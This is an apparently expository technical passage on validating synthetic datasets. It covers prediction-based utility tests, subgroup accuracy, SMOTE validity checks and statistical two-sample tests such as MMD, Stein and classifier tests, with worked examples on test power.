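The usual way to measure utility is to train a model on synthetic records and test it on real ones. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes comparing this model with one that has the same design and settings but is trained on real records, with both tested on real data. If the planned use is to train exactly that kind of model, this test comes close to checking validity directly.

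The prediction test is much weaker evidence about other uses of the synthetic data. As Platzer and Reutterer point out, it covers only the relation between the chosen outcome and its predictors. The result changes with the outcome, and an easy task or a crude model can hide errors. A model for predicting death may do well even if the generator has destroyed the relation between income and smoking.

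Some accuracy measures also miss errors in the size of predicted risks. The area under the curve, for example, depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. Suppose a generator doubles everyone's odds of default. A model trained on its output could reach the same area under the curve as one trained on real data, but a lender who used its predicted risks would set aside almost twice as much money as necessary. Xu's simulations also showed that a model can predict outcomes well even when the synthetic data give the wrong treatment effect.

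Copying training records doesn't lower the accuracy of models trained on synthetic data. If a generator reproduced its training records exactly, a model trained on the copies would match one trained on the real data. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning*, followed several generators as they trained on only a few hundred census records. As the generators trained longer, models trained on their output became more accurate, while the synthetic records moved closer to the training records than to held-out ones.

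Some researchers reverse the procedure and use synthetic data as the test set. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a COVID-19 classifier trained on real images was 99.6% accurate on 16,761 real image slices and 98.7% accurate on the same number of synthetic ones. Measures that depend on the threshold for a positive result, such as precision, differed by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points between the two sets. How well the synthetic images worked as a test for a patient group depended on the group's size.

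### Small groups inside a good average

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, Σ w_g a_g, where w_g is the share of group g and a_g is the accuracy within it, so a large loss of accuracy in a small group barely changes it. Suppose a model trained on real data is 90% accurate for every group. A model trained on synthetic data is also 90% accurate for 98% of patients, but only 50% accurate for the remaining 2%, whom the generator represented badly. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%, only 0.8 percentage points below that of the model trained on real data.

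Errors in different groups can also cancel out, as in the lender's file. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which covers synthetic samples for behavioural research, therefore recommends reporting results by group. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the synthetic data and, where sample sizes allow, combine the two or three attributes that matter most for the decision. Comparing group averages is not enough, because a model can reproduce a minority's average opinion while removing the disagreement among its members.

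*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* gives similar advice about auditing scores by subgroup. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* recommends checking common and rare conditions separately, because synthetic patients may reproduce common combinations of illnesses but not the course of a rare illness.

A tester can calculate a score for every small group, but many of those scores will be too uncertain to support a decision because the samples are so small. If the tester holds out 1,000 patients, a group that makes up 2% of them has 20 members. An estimated accuracy of 50% among those 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 35% or 65%.

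### Whether good scores predict good results

Developers often have to choose a generator before they know how the data will be used. They use broad scores, which compare whole distributions, hoping these predict how well a particular analysis will work. *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods* (El Emam, 2022) tested this for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes such as death or survival.

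The study covered 30 health datasets of 87 to 44,842 patients and three generators, namely a Bayesian network, a GAN and a chain of decision trees. Each generator produced 20 synthetic versions of each dataset. Six broad scores then ranked the generators:

- The Hellinger distance compares Gaussian copulas fitted to the real and synthetic tables.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the records of one table to obtain the other.
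- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity of records within and between the two tables.
- A cluster measure groups all the records together and checks the share of real ones in each cluster.
- Two scores measure how well a classifier tells real records from synthetic ones.

For each dataset, El Emam checked whether the generator with the best score also gave the prediction accuracy closest to that of the real data. The test statistic L would be 420 if a score put the three generators in the right order every time, and about 360 if it ordered them at random. For the area under the curve, L ranged from 384 for maximum mean discrepancy to 398 for the Hellinger distance. All six results were statistically significant, and El Emam concluded that all the scores work well and that the Hellinger distance works slightly better than the others.

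That is good evidence that the scores beat chance, but they were not always right. A completely reversed order lowers L by 4 points, so with a total of 398, even the order given by the Hellinger distance was wrong on at least six of the 30 datasets. A correct order also doesn't show that the best generator is good enough.

The measure of success was weaker than train on synthetic, test on real. El Emam calculated one accuracy within the real data and another within the synthetic data, then compared the two numbers. If a generator reversed every relation, so that healthy patients died and sick ones survived, a model could predict the synthetic deaths just as accurately as the real ones. (El Emam also declared a financial interest in Replica Analytics, a company that collaborated on the study.)

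*Should we synthesize more than we need*, a later medical study from 2025, cites the ranking result to support the cluster measure, but separately tests whether predictions and population inferences carry over.

Other results since then are less encouraging. *TabStruct* (2025) compares 13 generators on 29 datasets. For some of the datasets, the researchers know which variables depend on which, so they can measure how much of this structure survives in the synthetic data. No existing score correlated strongly with how well the generators preserved the structure of the whole table. According to *TabFORGE* (2026), which uses the same framework, prediction tests track the structure around the predicted outcome. This fits the limitation that Platzer and Reutterer described, since a test of one outcome mainly reveals errors near that outcome.

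The studies tested different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. A score can help researchers choose among three very different generators for logistic regression and still not show whether a generator preserved some other part of the data.

### A pattern over time that the scores missed

For example, ReLEAF, a Japanese platform for sharing educational records, lets researchers explore synthetic versions of pupils' study logs and then submit their code to run on the real ones. In a pilot with 25 requests, the real data confirmed an average of 36% of the findings from the synthetic data. Groups of pupils with similar fidelity scores had very different confirmation rates. In *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, Inoue and Yasutake (2026) looked for a property that those scores did not compare.

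They studied four yearly cohorts of 117 to 120 pupils over 18 weeks. For each week, they connected any two pupils whose study times were similar across six parts of the day, then counted the separate groups, including pupils on their own. The average number of groups in the synthetic data was close to the real average in two cohorts and less close in the other two. But the number varied 2.6 to 4.9 times as much from week to week in the real data as in the synthetic data. A researcher using the synthetic data would have seen little change in the class's divisions over the term and might not have investigated what caused the real changes.

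The changes also came in the wrong weeks. Synthetic pupils studied unusually hard in the week of the mid-term examination, but real pupils did not. The platform uses a language model to write the generator from summary statistics and a description of the data. The summary statistics did not show which weeks were busy, but the published description includes the examination dates, so the model may have written in extra study for that week.

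Inoue and Yasutake also used a control that requires no real data. Within each week, they shuffled every column separately among the pupils, which preserves each column's distribution exactly but breaks the links between columns. If a dataset has the same pattern of groups as its shuffled copies, the pattern reflects only those weekly distributions. All four real cohorts differed clearly from their shuffled copies, but three of the four synthetic cohorts did not.

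To find out whether any generator could do better, the researchers used three known methods to make synthetic versions of Open University records from four courses with 376 to 2,049 students. The column-shuffled version reproduced the general decline in the number of groups during the course but missed much of the remaining change. A Gaussian copula that preserved the rank correlations of students' activity across the whole course did much better. Its variation over the weeks was within 3.5% of the real figure, and its average number of groups was within 6%.

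A third version, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution, differed from its own shuffled copies even more than the real data did, yet its average number of groups was wrong by 28% to 143%. Comparing a dataset with its shuffled copies can therefore show that it has little structure, but not whether the structure it has is right.

The evidence on the school platform comes from one subject at one school. Much of the gap could also have a simple cause, since average study time varied far more from week to week in the real data than in the synthetic data. Comparing weekly averages would probably have revealed this without counting groups. The platform's scores compared the distributions of summary statistics for each part of the day, so they did not measure differences between weeks.

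### Held-out data as the yardstick

Even two samples of real people differ by chance, so a tester needs to know how large a difference to expect. Platzer and Reutterer split the real records at random into a training set T and a held-out set H of equal size, and fit the generator only to T. They then calculate the average distance F(T, S) between the training and synthetic data, and compare it with the distance F(T, H) between the two real sets:

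ratio = F(T, S) / F(T, H).

A ratio of 1 means that the synthetic data are as close to the training data as fresh real data would be. In a census table, for example, the age distributions of the two real halves differed by 2.7%, so a generator with the same difference has done as well as one can ask on that column. A ratio well below 1 is a warning that the generator has copied accidental details of T. Of seven generators, the chain of decision trees in the package synthpop had one of the two highest fidelity scores but was systematically too close to its training records. (The other was a product of MOSTLY AI, which Platzer represents.)

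The training records alone cannot establish whether synthetic records are accurate. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, prove this for an extreme case. For example, a type of patient might make up one in 10,000 of the population, and a generator might produce only such patients and label them all as having a complication. With 1,000 training records, there is at most a 10% chance that even one comes from a patient of this type. The training data will therefore usually look the same whether all such patients have the complication or none do. In this case, the tester would need roughly 10,000 new real records to tell the two situations apart.

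### Rare cases checked against their own parents

Most generators are less extreme, but the usual check on synthetic rare cases has a more immediate problem because it relies on the same data that produced them. Developers use SMOTE and its many variants to add synthetic cases of medical complications or fraud to a training set. A synthetic case passes the check if the nearest real record in its source data is also a rare case.

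A SMOTE case lies between two real rare cases, its parents:

x̃ = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1.

A synthetic case is never farther from its nearer parent than half the distance between its two parents, so that parent is often the nearest real record. When it is, the synthetic case passes regardless of the surrounding population, because both parents are rare cases. Hassanat and colleagues call this parent leakage. More data doesn't remove it, because as the dataset grows, the parents and the other records all get closer to the synthetic case, and the parents still tend to be nearer.

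The check should measure invalidity, which Hassanat and colleagues define as the average of 1 − η(x̃) over a generator's synthetic cases. Here η(x) is the probability that a real person with characteristics x is a rare case. If 30% of real patients with the same characteristics as a synthetic complication case have the complication, that case contributes 0.7. This measure is narrower than validity for a use because it concerns only the label of each synthetic case.

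To estimate invalidity, they split the rare and the common cases at random into halves A and B. They run the generator only on A, so no synthetic case has a parent in B, and then find the nearest record in the held-out half B for each synthetic case. The estimate is the share of synthetic cases whose nearest record is a common case, averaged over five random splits. With enough records in B, the nearest one has almost the same characteristics as the synthetic case, so its chance of being a rare case is close to η(x̃).

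To test the estimator, Hassanat and colleagues took datasets with plenty of rare cases and hid most of them. They ran the generators on what remained and scored the synthetic cases with the help of the hidden real ones. This gave 1,040 combinations of dataset, method and degree of imbalance:

| Dataset | Average error of the usual check | Average error of the split-half estimator | Combinations in which the usual check understated invalidity |
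|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 0.318 | 0.052 | 96% |
| Telescope signals | 0.357 | 0.039 | 99% |
| Diabetes | 0.592 | 0.036 | 97% |
| Card fraud | 0.133 | 0.037 | 96% |

Hassanat and colleagues repeated an earlier audit of 91 methods on three clinical datasets, where a method passed if its invalidity was below 0.10. Under the usual check, 30 methods had passed for diabetes, 14 for deaths after lung surgery and 19 for heart disease. None passed on any dataset with the split-half estimator. The lung surgery dataset has only 70 deaths, which leaves 35 in each half and inflates its estimated invalidity of 0.83. They put the true level at roughly 0.3 to 0.55, which is still far above the 0.10 limit.

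SMOTEFUNA, their own earlier method, was one of the failures. It keeps a synthetic case only if the nearest real record is a rare case, so it always gets a perfect score on the usual check. On the heart disease data, however, the split-half estimator gave it an invalidity of 49%.

### When real rare cases fail too

There is an obvious objection to this audit, which Hassanat and colleagues test themselves. They took real rare cases from A, changed nothing, and scored them against B as if they were synthetic:

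| Dataset | Median invalidity of synthetic cases | Invalidity of real rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Lung surgery | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Card fraud | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Real patients score about as badly on invalidity as synthetic ones when the classes overlap, meaning that people with the same characteristics can have different outcomes. If every complication occurs in a high-risk group where 20% of patients have one, the nearest neighbour of a real patient with a complication is usually a patient without one. A perfect generator would therefore have an invalidity of 0.8, even though its patients would be realistic.

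Hassanat and colleagues reply that by "invalid" they mean that most people like the case belong to the common class, not that the case is unrealistic. They argue that this is what matters when a developer adds many such cases to a training set. Suppose 2% of patients have a complication and the developer adds synthetic ones until half the records do. This multiplies the odds of a complication by 49, so a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of 50%. If the synthetic complications follow the real distribution exactly, the developer could get the same effect by giving real complications more weight, and could correct the predicted risks afterwards. Otherwise, the synthetic records add an error that no uniform correction can remove.

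When the classes hardly overlap, synthetic cases can have low invalidity, but an ordinary model already works well. Card fraud is close to this situation. On European card transactions, 56 of 69 methods passed the usual check and 15 passed the split-half version. Only 3 of 75 methods produced a better fraud detector than training on the real data alone, and they raised F1 by at most 0.005. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds found with the share of alarms that are correct. About 95% of the methods made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

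Across six datasets, with up to three model types on each, no method's gain over the best simple alternative was statistically significant. The simple alternatives were using the real data unchanged, giving rare cases more weight, or moving the alarm threshold. But on the smaller datasets, this is only weak evidence that there is no gain. For diabetes, the best method improved F1 by 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.079, so a useful improvement remains possible.

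The reply is convincing when a generator that has learned only from a training set is used to enlarge that set. Hassanat and colleagues accept that outside knowledge could make synthetic cases useful, which fits the earlier example of medical images from a generator trained on additional collections. But their limit of 0.10 doesn't work for synthetic data meant to replace real records, because it can reject a perfect copy of the population.

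Requiring low invalidity can even favour a generator that leaves out borderline cases. Real frauds have an invalidity of 0.18, and the 15 methods that passed on the fraud data had to score lower than that. A generator can do this by producing only obvious frauds and none that resemble ordinary payments. A tester who needs synthetic data to stand in for real data should therefore score held-out real rare cases in the same way and look for synthetic cases with a similar invalidity. A much higher invalidity suggests that the generator puts rare cases in the wrong places, and a much lower one suggests that it omits the borderline cases.

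## Statistical tests of the whole distribution

A quality score measures how far apart two tables are. A statistical test compares that distance with the distances that chance would produce if both tables came from the same distribution. A test can use all the columns at once, so it can detect faults that scores for single columns or pairs of columns miss. But it needs enough real records to detect a small fault, and people often misread the result.

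### From a score to a test

The usual score for synthetic images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The software passes real and synthetic images through an image-recognition network and compares the averages and covariances of the resulting features. A lower FID is better, but there is no set value at which a generator passes. Xu and Reinert (2022), in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models*, point out that such scores let researchers compare generators but provide no significance test. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes another score, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. Because this score is a pseudometric, it can also be zero when they differ.

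A test adds a null hypothesis, here that the held-out real records and the synthetic ones come from the same distribution. It also limits how often the tester rejects a null hypothesis that is true, usually to 5%. Any score can become a test by permutation:

1. Calculate the score for the real and the synthetic records.
2. Pool the records and shuffle the labels "real" and "synthetic" among them.
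3. Recalculate the score with the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 19 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the original, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. When the null hypothesis is true, the original labels are equivalent to one more random shuffle, so p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any number of records, as long as they are independent and the real ones are held out. If each patient has ten readings, the tester has to shuffle the labels by patient, so that all ten readings get the same label.

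### Training a classifier to tell real from synthetic

In a classifier two-sample test, the tester trains a model on half of the labelled records to tell real from synthetic, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 500 real and 500 synthetic records in the second half, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the tester rejects the generator if accuracy exceeds about 52.6%.

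*Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* gives a theoretical basis for such tests. An ideal observer makes the best possible use of the information in each image. If even this observer has an area under the curve of 0.5 when distinguishing real from synthetic images, the two distributions match exactly.

A result near 0.5 may only mean that the classifier could not represent the difference between the real and synthetic data. In the earlier genotype example, the synthetic data matched every pair of variables but lost the interaction between treatment and genotype. A logistic regression without interaction terms would do no better than guessing on those data. The best possible classifier would be 55% accurate, but a decision tree might also miss the interaction.

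A related measure uses the classifier's predicted probabilities. Marín (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetically Generated Data from Small Sample Sizes*, gives it as

pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − 0.5)²,

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that record i is synthetic. The measure is zero if the classifier is undecided about every record and 0.25 if it is certain about all of them. Marín does not count this measure as a hypothesis test, because it relies on a classifier that learns to identify real and synthetic records. A flexible classifier can also reach a high value by memorising the records it trained on, even when the two distributions are the same. A tester can turn the measure into a test by permutation, but has to retrain the classifier after every shuffle.

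### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It uses a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two records. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). With γ = 0.5, two records at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

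where x and x′ are real records and y and y′ synthetic ones. It is zero if the distributions are the same, because a real record is then as similar to a synthetic record, on average, as to another real one. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case. Permutation supplies the p-value.

For the genotype example, we can use a simpler kernel that is 1 if two patients have the same treatment, genotype and outcome, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the real and synthetic data in the share of patients with each of the eight combinations. Each share is wrong by 2.5 percentage points, so MMD² = 8 × 0.025² = 0.005. Two samples of 1,000 patients from the same population would typically give about 0.0017, so a test on these three columns would usually detect the missing interaction. In a table with 50 columns, the same fault is harder to detect because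 patients differ in so many other ways.

The test's power also depends on γ. If γ is very large, almost every record counts as unlike every other. If it is very small, the comparison mostly reflects differences in the averages. A common rule sets γ from the median distance between records. MMDAgg instead combines tests that use different kernels while controlling the overall error rate.

### Tests of one variable given others

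Sometimes a tester needs a synthetic file to match the real distribution of an outcome given other variables, but not the distribution of those other variables. For example, a lender may want accurate default rates for each type of employment in a synthetic file that deliberately includes more self-employed borrowers than the real one. A test of the joint distribution would reject this file because the mix of borrowers differs. A conditional test compares P(default | employment) in the two files, so it would not reject the synthetic file for that difference alone.

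Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, used a conditional form of MMD in an audit with 110,001 US crash records. A chain of decision trees failed all the conditional tests, with p below 0.001. A Gaussian copula passed the checks on single variables and had a p-value of 0.105 on the conditional test, which Rafe and Das call borderline. The copula is not rejected at the 5% level, but this doesn't establish that it preserved the conditional distributions. The p-values also don't measure how large the errors are or show whether those errors would change a decision about road safety.

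### A Stein test for generators that can only be sampled

A two-sample test treats real and synthetic records alike, although real records are scarce and a generator can produce as many synthetic ones as needed. Xu and Reinert designed a test that uses this difference by estimating the generator's distribution from a large synthetic sample, then checking whether the real records fit it. The test works for GANs and similar generators, which produce samples but provide no formula for their probability density.

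The test uses an identity from the statistician Charles Stein. Let q be a density and s(x) the slope of log q(x). For any suitable function f,

E[f′(x) + f(x)s(x)] = 0 if x comes from q.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope is s(x) = −x. With f(x) = x, the expression inside the brackets is 1 − x², which averages zero because the variance is 1. If real records with the same mean had a variance of 1.5, the average would be −0.5, which would be evidence that they do not come from q.

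One function can miss a difference that another reveals. A kernel therefore supplies a large family of functions, and a formula gives the largest discrepancy that any of them produces. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a large number of synthetic records.
2. For each column, or a random selection of columns, use these records to estimate the slope of the log density given the other columns. When there are many columns, replace the others by a summary such as their mean.
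3. Calculate the discrepancy τ for the n real records.
4. Draw many new synthetic sets of n records each and calculate the discrepancy for every set.
5. Reject the generator if τ is larger than 95% of the discrepancies from step 4.

Xu and Reinert applied this test and MMDAgg to images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They drew 600 images from each digit generator and used 100 for the test; for photographs, the numbers were 800 and 200. As a control, they replaced the generator with random draws from its own training images. These are the rejection rates at the 5% level:

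| Source of images | Stein test | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: simple GAN | 100% | 100% |
| Digits: convolutional GAN | 92% | 73% |
| Digits: variational autoencoder | 100% | 93% |
| Digits: score-based generator | 100% | 100% |
| Digits: training images | 3% | 6% |
| Photographs: convolutional GAN | 68% | 48% |
| Photographs: score-based generator | 73% | 57% |
| Photographs: training images | 6% | 7% |

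The Stein test rejected most of the generators more often than MMDAgg did, with a similar rate of false rejections. In simulations with normal distributions, its power also rose faster as the number of synthetic records grew. But the control shows that both tests, like the prediction tests described earlier, fail to detect copied training data.

The summary in step 2 can also hide a fault. If the tester replaces the other columns with their mean, the test compares each column's distribution given that mean. A generator could get all of these distributions right but the relations between individual columns wrong. Xu and Reinert warn that the choice of summary can strongly affect the result and that the test may miss features.

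A discrepancy calculated from slopes can also miss an error in the size of a rare group that lies far from everyone else. If the group has share ε and density q₂, then log q(x) near it is approximately log ε + log q₂(x), whose slope does not depend on ε. The discrepancy is therefore almost the same whether the generator gives the group 1% of the records or 0.1%. The slope exists only for continuous variables, so the method needs changes before it can handle diagnosis codes or types of employment.

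### Learning the likelihood ratio

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions is to compare how probable the data are under each. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which physicists developed to look for unknown particles, builds on this result. *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, by Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, uses NPLM to test generators.

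One test uses a kernel-based classifier trained to distinguish real data from a reference sample drawn from the generator. The training objective makes the classifier's output an estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a record is under one distribution than under the other. A test statistic t is calculated from this output. Repeating the procedure with reference data in place of the real data shows which values of t occur by chance.

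Unlike a single p-value, the classifier also shows where the two distributions differ. If the likelihood ratio is far from 1 among older patients on dialysis, for instance, the generator represents those patients badly.

Cappelli and colleagues tested generators trained on mixtures of normal distributions with 4 to 64 variables, and then FlowSim, which simulates jets of particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The method had high power in both cases and detected faults that comparisons of single variables missed. Handling hundreds of variables and working with small or noisy reference samples remain open problems. Hospitals are also limited to data from real patients, whereas physicists can often run a detailed simulation to obtain more events for comparison.

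### Tests for medical images

An image can contain millions of pixels, far more than the number of images available for testing. Researchers therefore reduce each image to a smaller set of features, and they miss any fault outside those features. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examined two sets of synthetic mammograms, one of them from a GAN trained on about 10,000 images from Vietnam. Both sets had an FID between 10 and 50, the range that other studies report for such images. But some images contained shape artefacts, and the distribution of breast area in both sets differed from that of their patients.

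A method published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025 shows where synthetic images differ from real ones. GuanNan Wang and colleagues scanned the brains of people who were tapping their fingers and trained a diffusion model on the scans, according to William & Mary, Wang's university. They projected the real and synthetic brains onto a sphere to compare corresponding regions. They then used simultaneous confidence regions to compare the average images, and also compared the covariance between locations.

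"Simultaneous" means the error rate applies to the whole image. If a tester ran a separate 5% test at each of 10,000 locations, a perfect generator would still produce about 500 false alarms. A simultaneous region is wide enough to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. If the locations were independent, the tester would flag only differences above about 4.6 standard errors, instead of 2. Neighbouring locations usually vary together, so the actual threshold can be lower.

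The comparison showed that the synthetic images had activity in parts of the brain where the real scans had none. A mathematical transformation then brought the synthetic images much closer to the real ones. Locating the fault was more useful than a rejection alone because the researchers could correct it. But an average barely changes when a small group is missing, so the comparison might not detect that the synthetic images leave out patients with a rare pattern of activity.

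Topological methods compare shapes. A program can lower a brightness threshold step by step and record when separate bright patches appear and merge, and when holes open and fill. Each patch or hole becomes a bar that runs from the threshold where it appears to the one where it disappears, and an object's bars form its barcode. Kumar and Dhar (2026), in *Identifying Topological Differences in Two Populations of Random Geometric Objects*, calculate a barcode for every object and then run a two-sample test on the barcodes. The approach goes back at least to Robinson and Turner (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, who proposed a randomisation test based on distances between persistence diagrams, which hold the same information as barcodes.

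Results on real tissue give some idea of these tests' power. *Central Limit Theorems for Functionals of Persistence Diagrams* (2026) compares 40 images of breast cancer with 40 of mastopathy, a benign condition. With mastopathy as the null model, a test of the connected pieces rejected 92.5% of the cancer images at the 5% level, and a test of the holes rejected 77.5%. Dividing the diagrams into several regions worked badly because many regions were empty. However, distinguishing cancer from benign tissue may be much easier than detecting a small fault in a generator.

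In November 2026, Yulia Gel, Jaidev Goel and colleagues published a topological method for validating synthetic data in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that they tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. Varying the dose is sensible because a generator might reproduce images at one dose and fail at another. The announcement gives no error rates or numbers of images, so readers cannot tell from it how small a fault the method can detect.

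Gel and colleagues want trials with synthetic images to reach the same conclusions as trials with patients, and they are discussing a customised version with the US Food and Drug Administration. Matching shapes is only indirect evidence that the conclusions would agree. These barcodes do not record where a patch lies, for example, so moving a tumour to another part of the breast could leave them unchanged. To test agreement directly, the researchers would have to run the trial's analysis on both real and synthetic images.

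### A missing group of one per cent

Suppose a generator omits a group that makes up 1% of real records and reproduces everyone else perfectly. A tester compares 1,000 held-out real records with 1,000 synthetic ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a column. With n real and m synthetic records, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

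1.36 √(1/n + 1/m),

which is 0.061 here. As with a lost tail, the true gap can't exceed the group's share of the records, which is 0.01.

The threshold falls to 0.01 with roughly 37,000 real and 37,000 synthetic records. Even this calculation assumes that the group's values all lie at one end of the column. If its members are unusual only in their combination of values, the gap in any one column can be much smaller. Generating more synthetic records helps only a little, because the threshold is still 0.043 with 1,000 real records and an unlimited number of synthetic ones.

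Tests that compare all the columns at once also have trouble detecting a small missing group. Omitting a group that makes up 1% of patients produces a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) of 0.01² times the MMD² between that group and everyone else, or at most 0.0002 with a Gaussian kernel. If two random patients have an average kernel similarity of 0.5, two samples of 1,000 from the same population typically give an MMD² of about 0.001.

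The best possible classifier labels members of the missing group "real" and everyone else "synthetic", and it is only 50.5% accurate. Counting the group directly works much better:

| Test with 1,000 records of each kind | Expected result | Result needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | True gap of at most 0.01 | Gap of 0.061 |
| Classifier, half the records used for testing | Accuracy of at most 50.5% | Accuracy of 52.6% |
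| Count of group members | 10 real, 0 synthetic | 6 real, 0 synthetic |

If the group were equally common in both tables, each of the ten members would be about as likely to be real as synthetic. The chance that all ten come from the same table would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. The number of members among 1,000 real records varies by chance but is at least six about 93% of the time, so a test based on this count has a power of about 93%.

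In principle, a classifier could approach this power. If the tester shuffled the test labels instead of using the fixed threshold of 52.6%, a classifier that had found the group would need only five real members and no synthetic ones in the test half to give a one-sided p-value of 0.03. But it would first have to find the group from about five examples among the 1,000 records in the training half. An exact likelihood ratio would do even better. The generator can't produce anyone in the group, so a single real member would rule it out as the source of the real data. A learned likelihood ratio, like the classifier, would have to find the group from very few examples.

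The count works because the tester already knows which group to look for. If the tester counts 100 groups and wants no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm, a simple correction requires p below 0.0005 for each group. The tester then needs 12 real members and no synthetic ones, rather than ten and none, and the power falls to about 30%. With 2,000 records of each kind, the power rises to about 98%. Choosing the groups before the test therefore makes sense, with priority for those that matter for the planned use, such as the borrowers most likely to default.

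### When a test finds no difference

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that two distributions are the same. Patel, Garg and Cherukuri (2026), in *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, make this mistake with synthetic records of network traffic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values above 0.05 for most features, and they say this "confirms" that the synthetic data preserve the real distributions.

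How much this result is worth depends on how many records went into the test. Patel and colleagues had 367,275 real records and 734,550 synthetic ones. If they used all of them, a gap of about 0.003 would have been significant, so a p-value above 0.05 would be good evidence that a feature's distribution was very close. With 1,000 records of each kind, the test could easily have missed a gap of 0.05. In either case, it would say nothing about relations between features. Their best model was 99.8% accurate on real traffic after training on real data, but 93.1% accurate after training on synthetic data, and it struggled more with anomalous traffic. (Some of that loss may come from their decision to generate more anomalies than the real data contained.)

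The same gap can pass or fail depending on the number of images compared. *MammoRGB* (2025) compares the overlap of image masks in 2,500 real mammograms with the overlap in 500 synthetic ones from each of three models. The largest gaps between the real and synthetic distributions were 0.077, 0.097 and 0.100 for the three models. All were significant because the threshold for these sample sizes is about 0.067. With only 500 real mammograms, the threshold would have been 0.086, and the model with a gap of 0.077 would have passed.

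A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. In the earlier example of a complication with 20 real cases and 10 synthetic ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The complication might be equally common in both sources, or more than two percentage points rarer in the synthetic data.

Tests with human readers have the same problem. In *Deep Synthesis of Realistic Medical Images*, 14 radiologists tried to tell synthetic mammograms from real ones. The researchers used only four pairs and planned to show each one several times, because low power could have led them to conclude wrongly that the images were indistinguishable. Repetition increases the power for those four pairs but can't reveal faults in the hundreds of other images they generated.

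### When a large sample finds a difference

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Suppose a generator makes everyone's blood pressure 0.1 mmHg too high and gets everything else right. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, a comparison of a million real and a million synthetic patients gives a p-value of about 0.0004. An error of 0.1 mmHg would change few medical decisions. With enough records, a tester will reject almost any generator, since none reproduces a population exactly.

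Real data can also fail these tests. Xu and Reinert tested CIFAR10.1, a collection of real photographs that other researchers had made to study how well image classifiers generalise. The Stein test rejected it as a match for CIFAR10 in 92% of trials, more often than it rejected either photograph generator. The photographs are useful for their purpose, but their distribution differs from CIFAR10's.

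Xu and Reinert conclude from the high rejection rates for digits that the generators are "not good enough". Because 100 test images were enough to reject them, the differences between synthetic and real digits are probably not tiny. But whether the images are good enough depends on their use, which the test does not take into account. A classifier trained on the synthetic digits might still recognize real ones accurately, and only testing that classifier would show whether it does.

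Some generators fail these tests because their developers changed the distribution on purpose. If a card issuer raises the share of fraud in a training set from 0.2% to 50%, the synthetic data will fail any sufficiently powerful test of the joint distribution. So will data from a generator that assigns treatments at random so that researchers can estimate an average effect. In these cases, the tester should compare the distributions that the developer meant to preserve and measure whether any remaining difference changes the downstream analysis. The tester can use an equivalence test, which a generator passes only if the data show that the difference is within a tolerance fixed in advance.

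## Confidence intervals and p-values from synthetic records

A generator can pass every test described so far and still lead to false findings. The usual formulas for confidence intervals and p-values assume that each record is a new observation of the population, which is not true of synthetic records. The output of a generator trained only on data from 500 patients contains no more information about the population than the original data, even if it produces a million records.

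An analysis is inferentially valid if its stated error rates are correct. Over many repetitions, its 95% confidence intervals contain the true population value 95% of the time, and its tests at the 5% level reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. Even when an estimate from synthetic data is close to the estimate from real data, its p-value can be badly wrong.

### More synthetic records, more false positives

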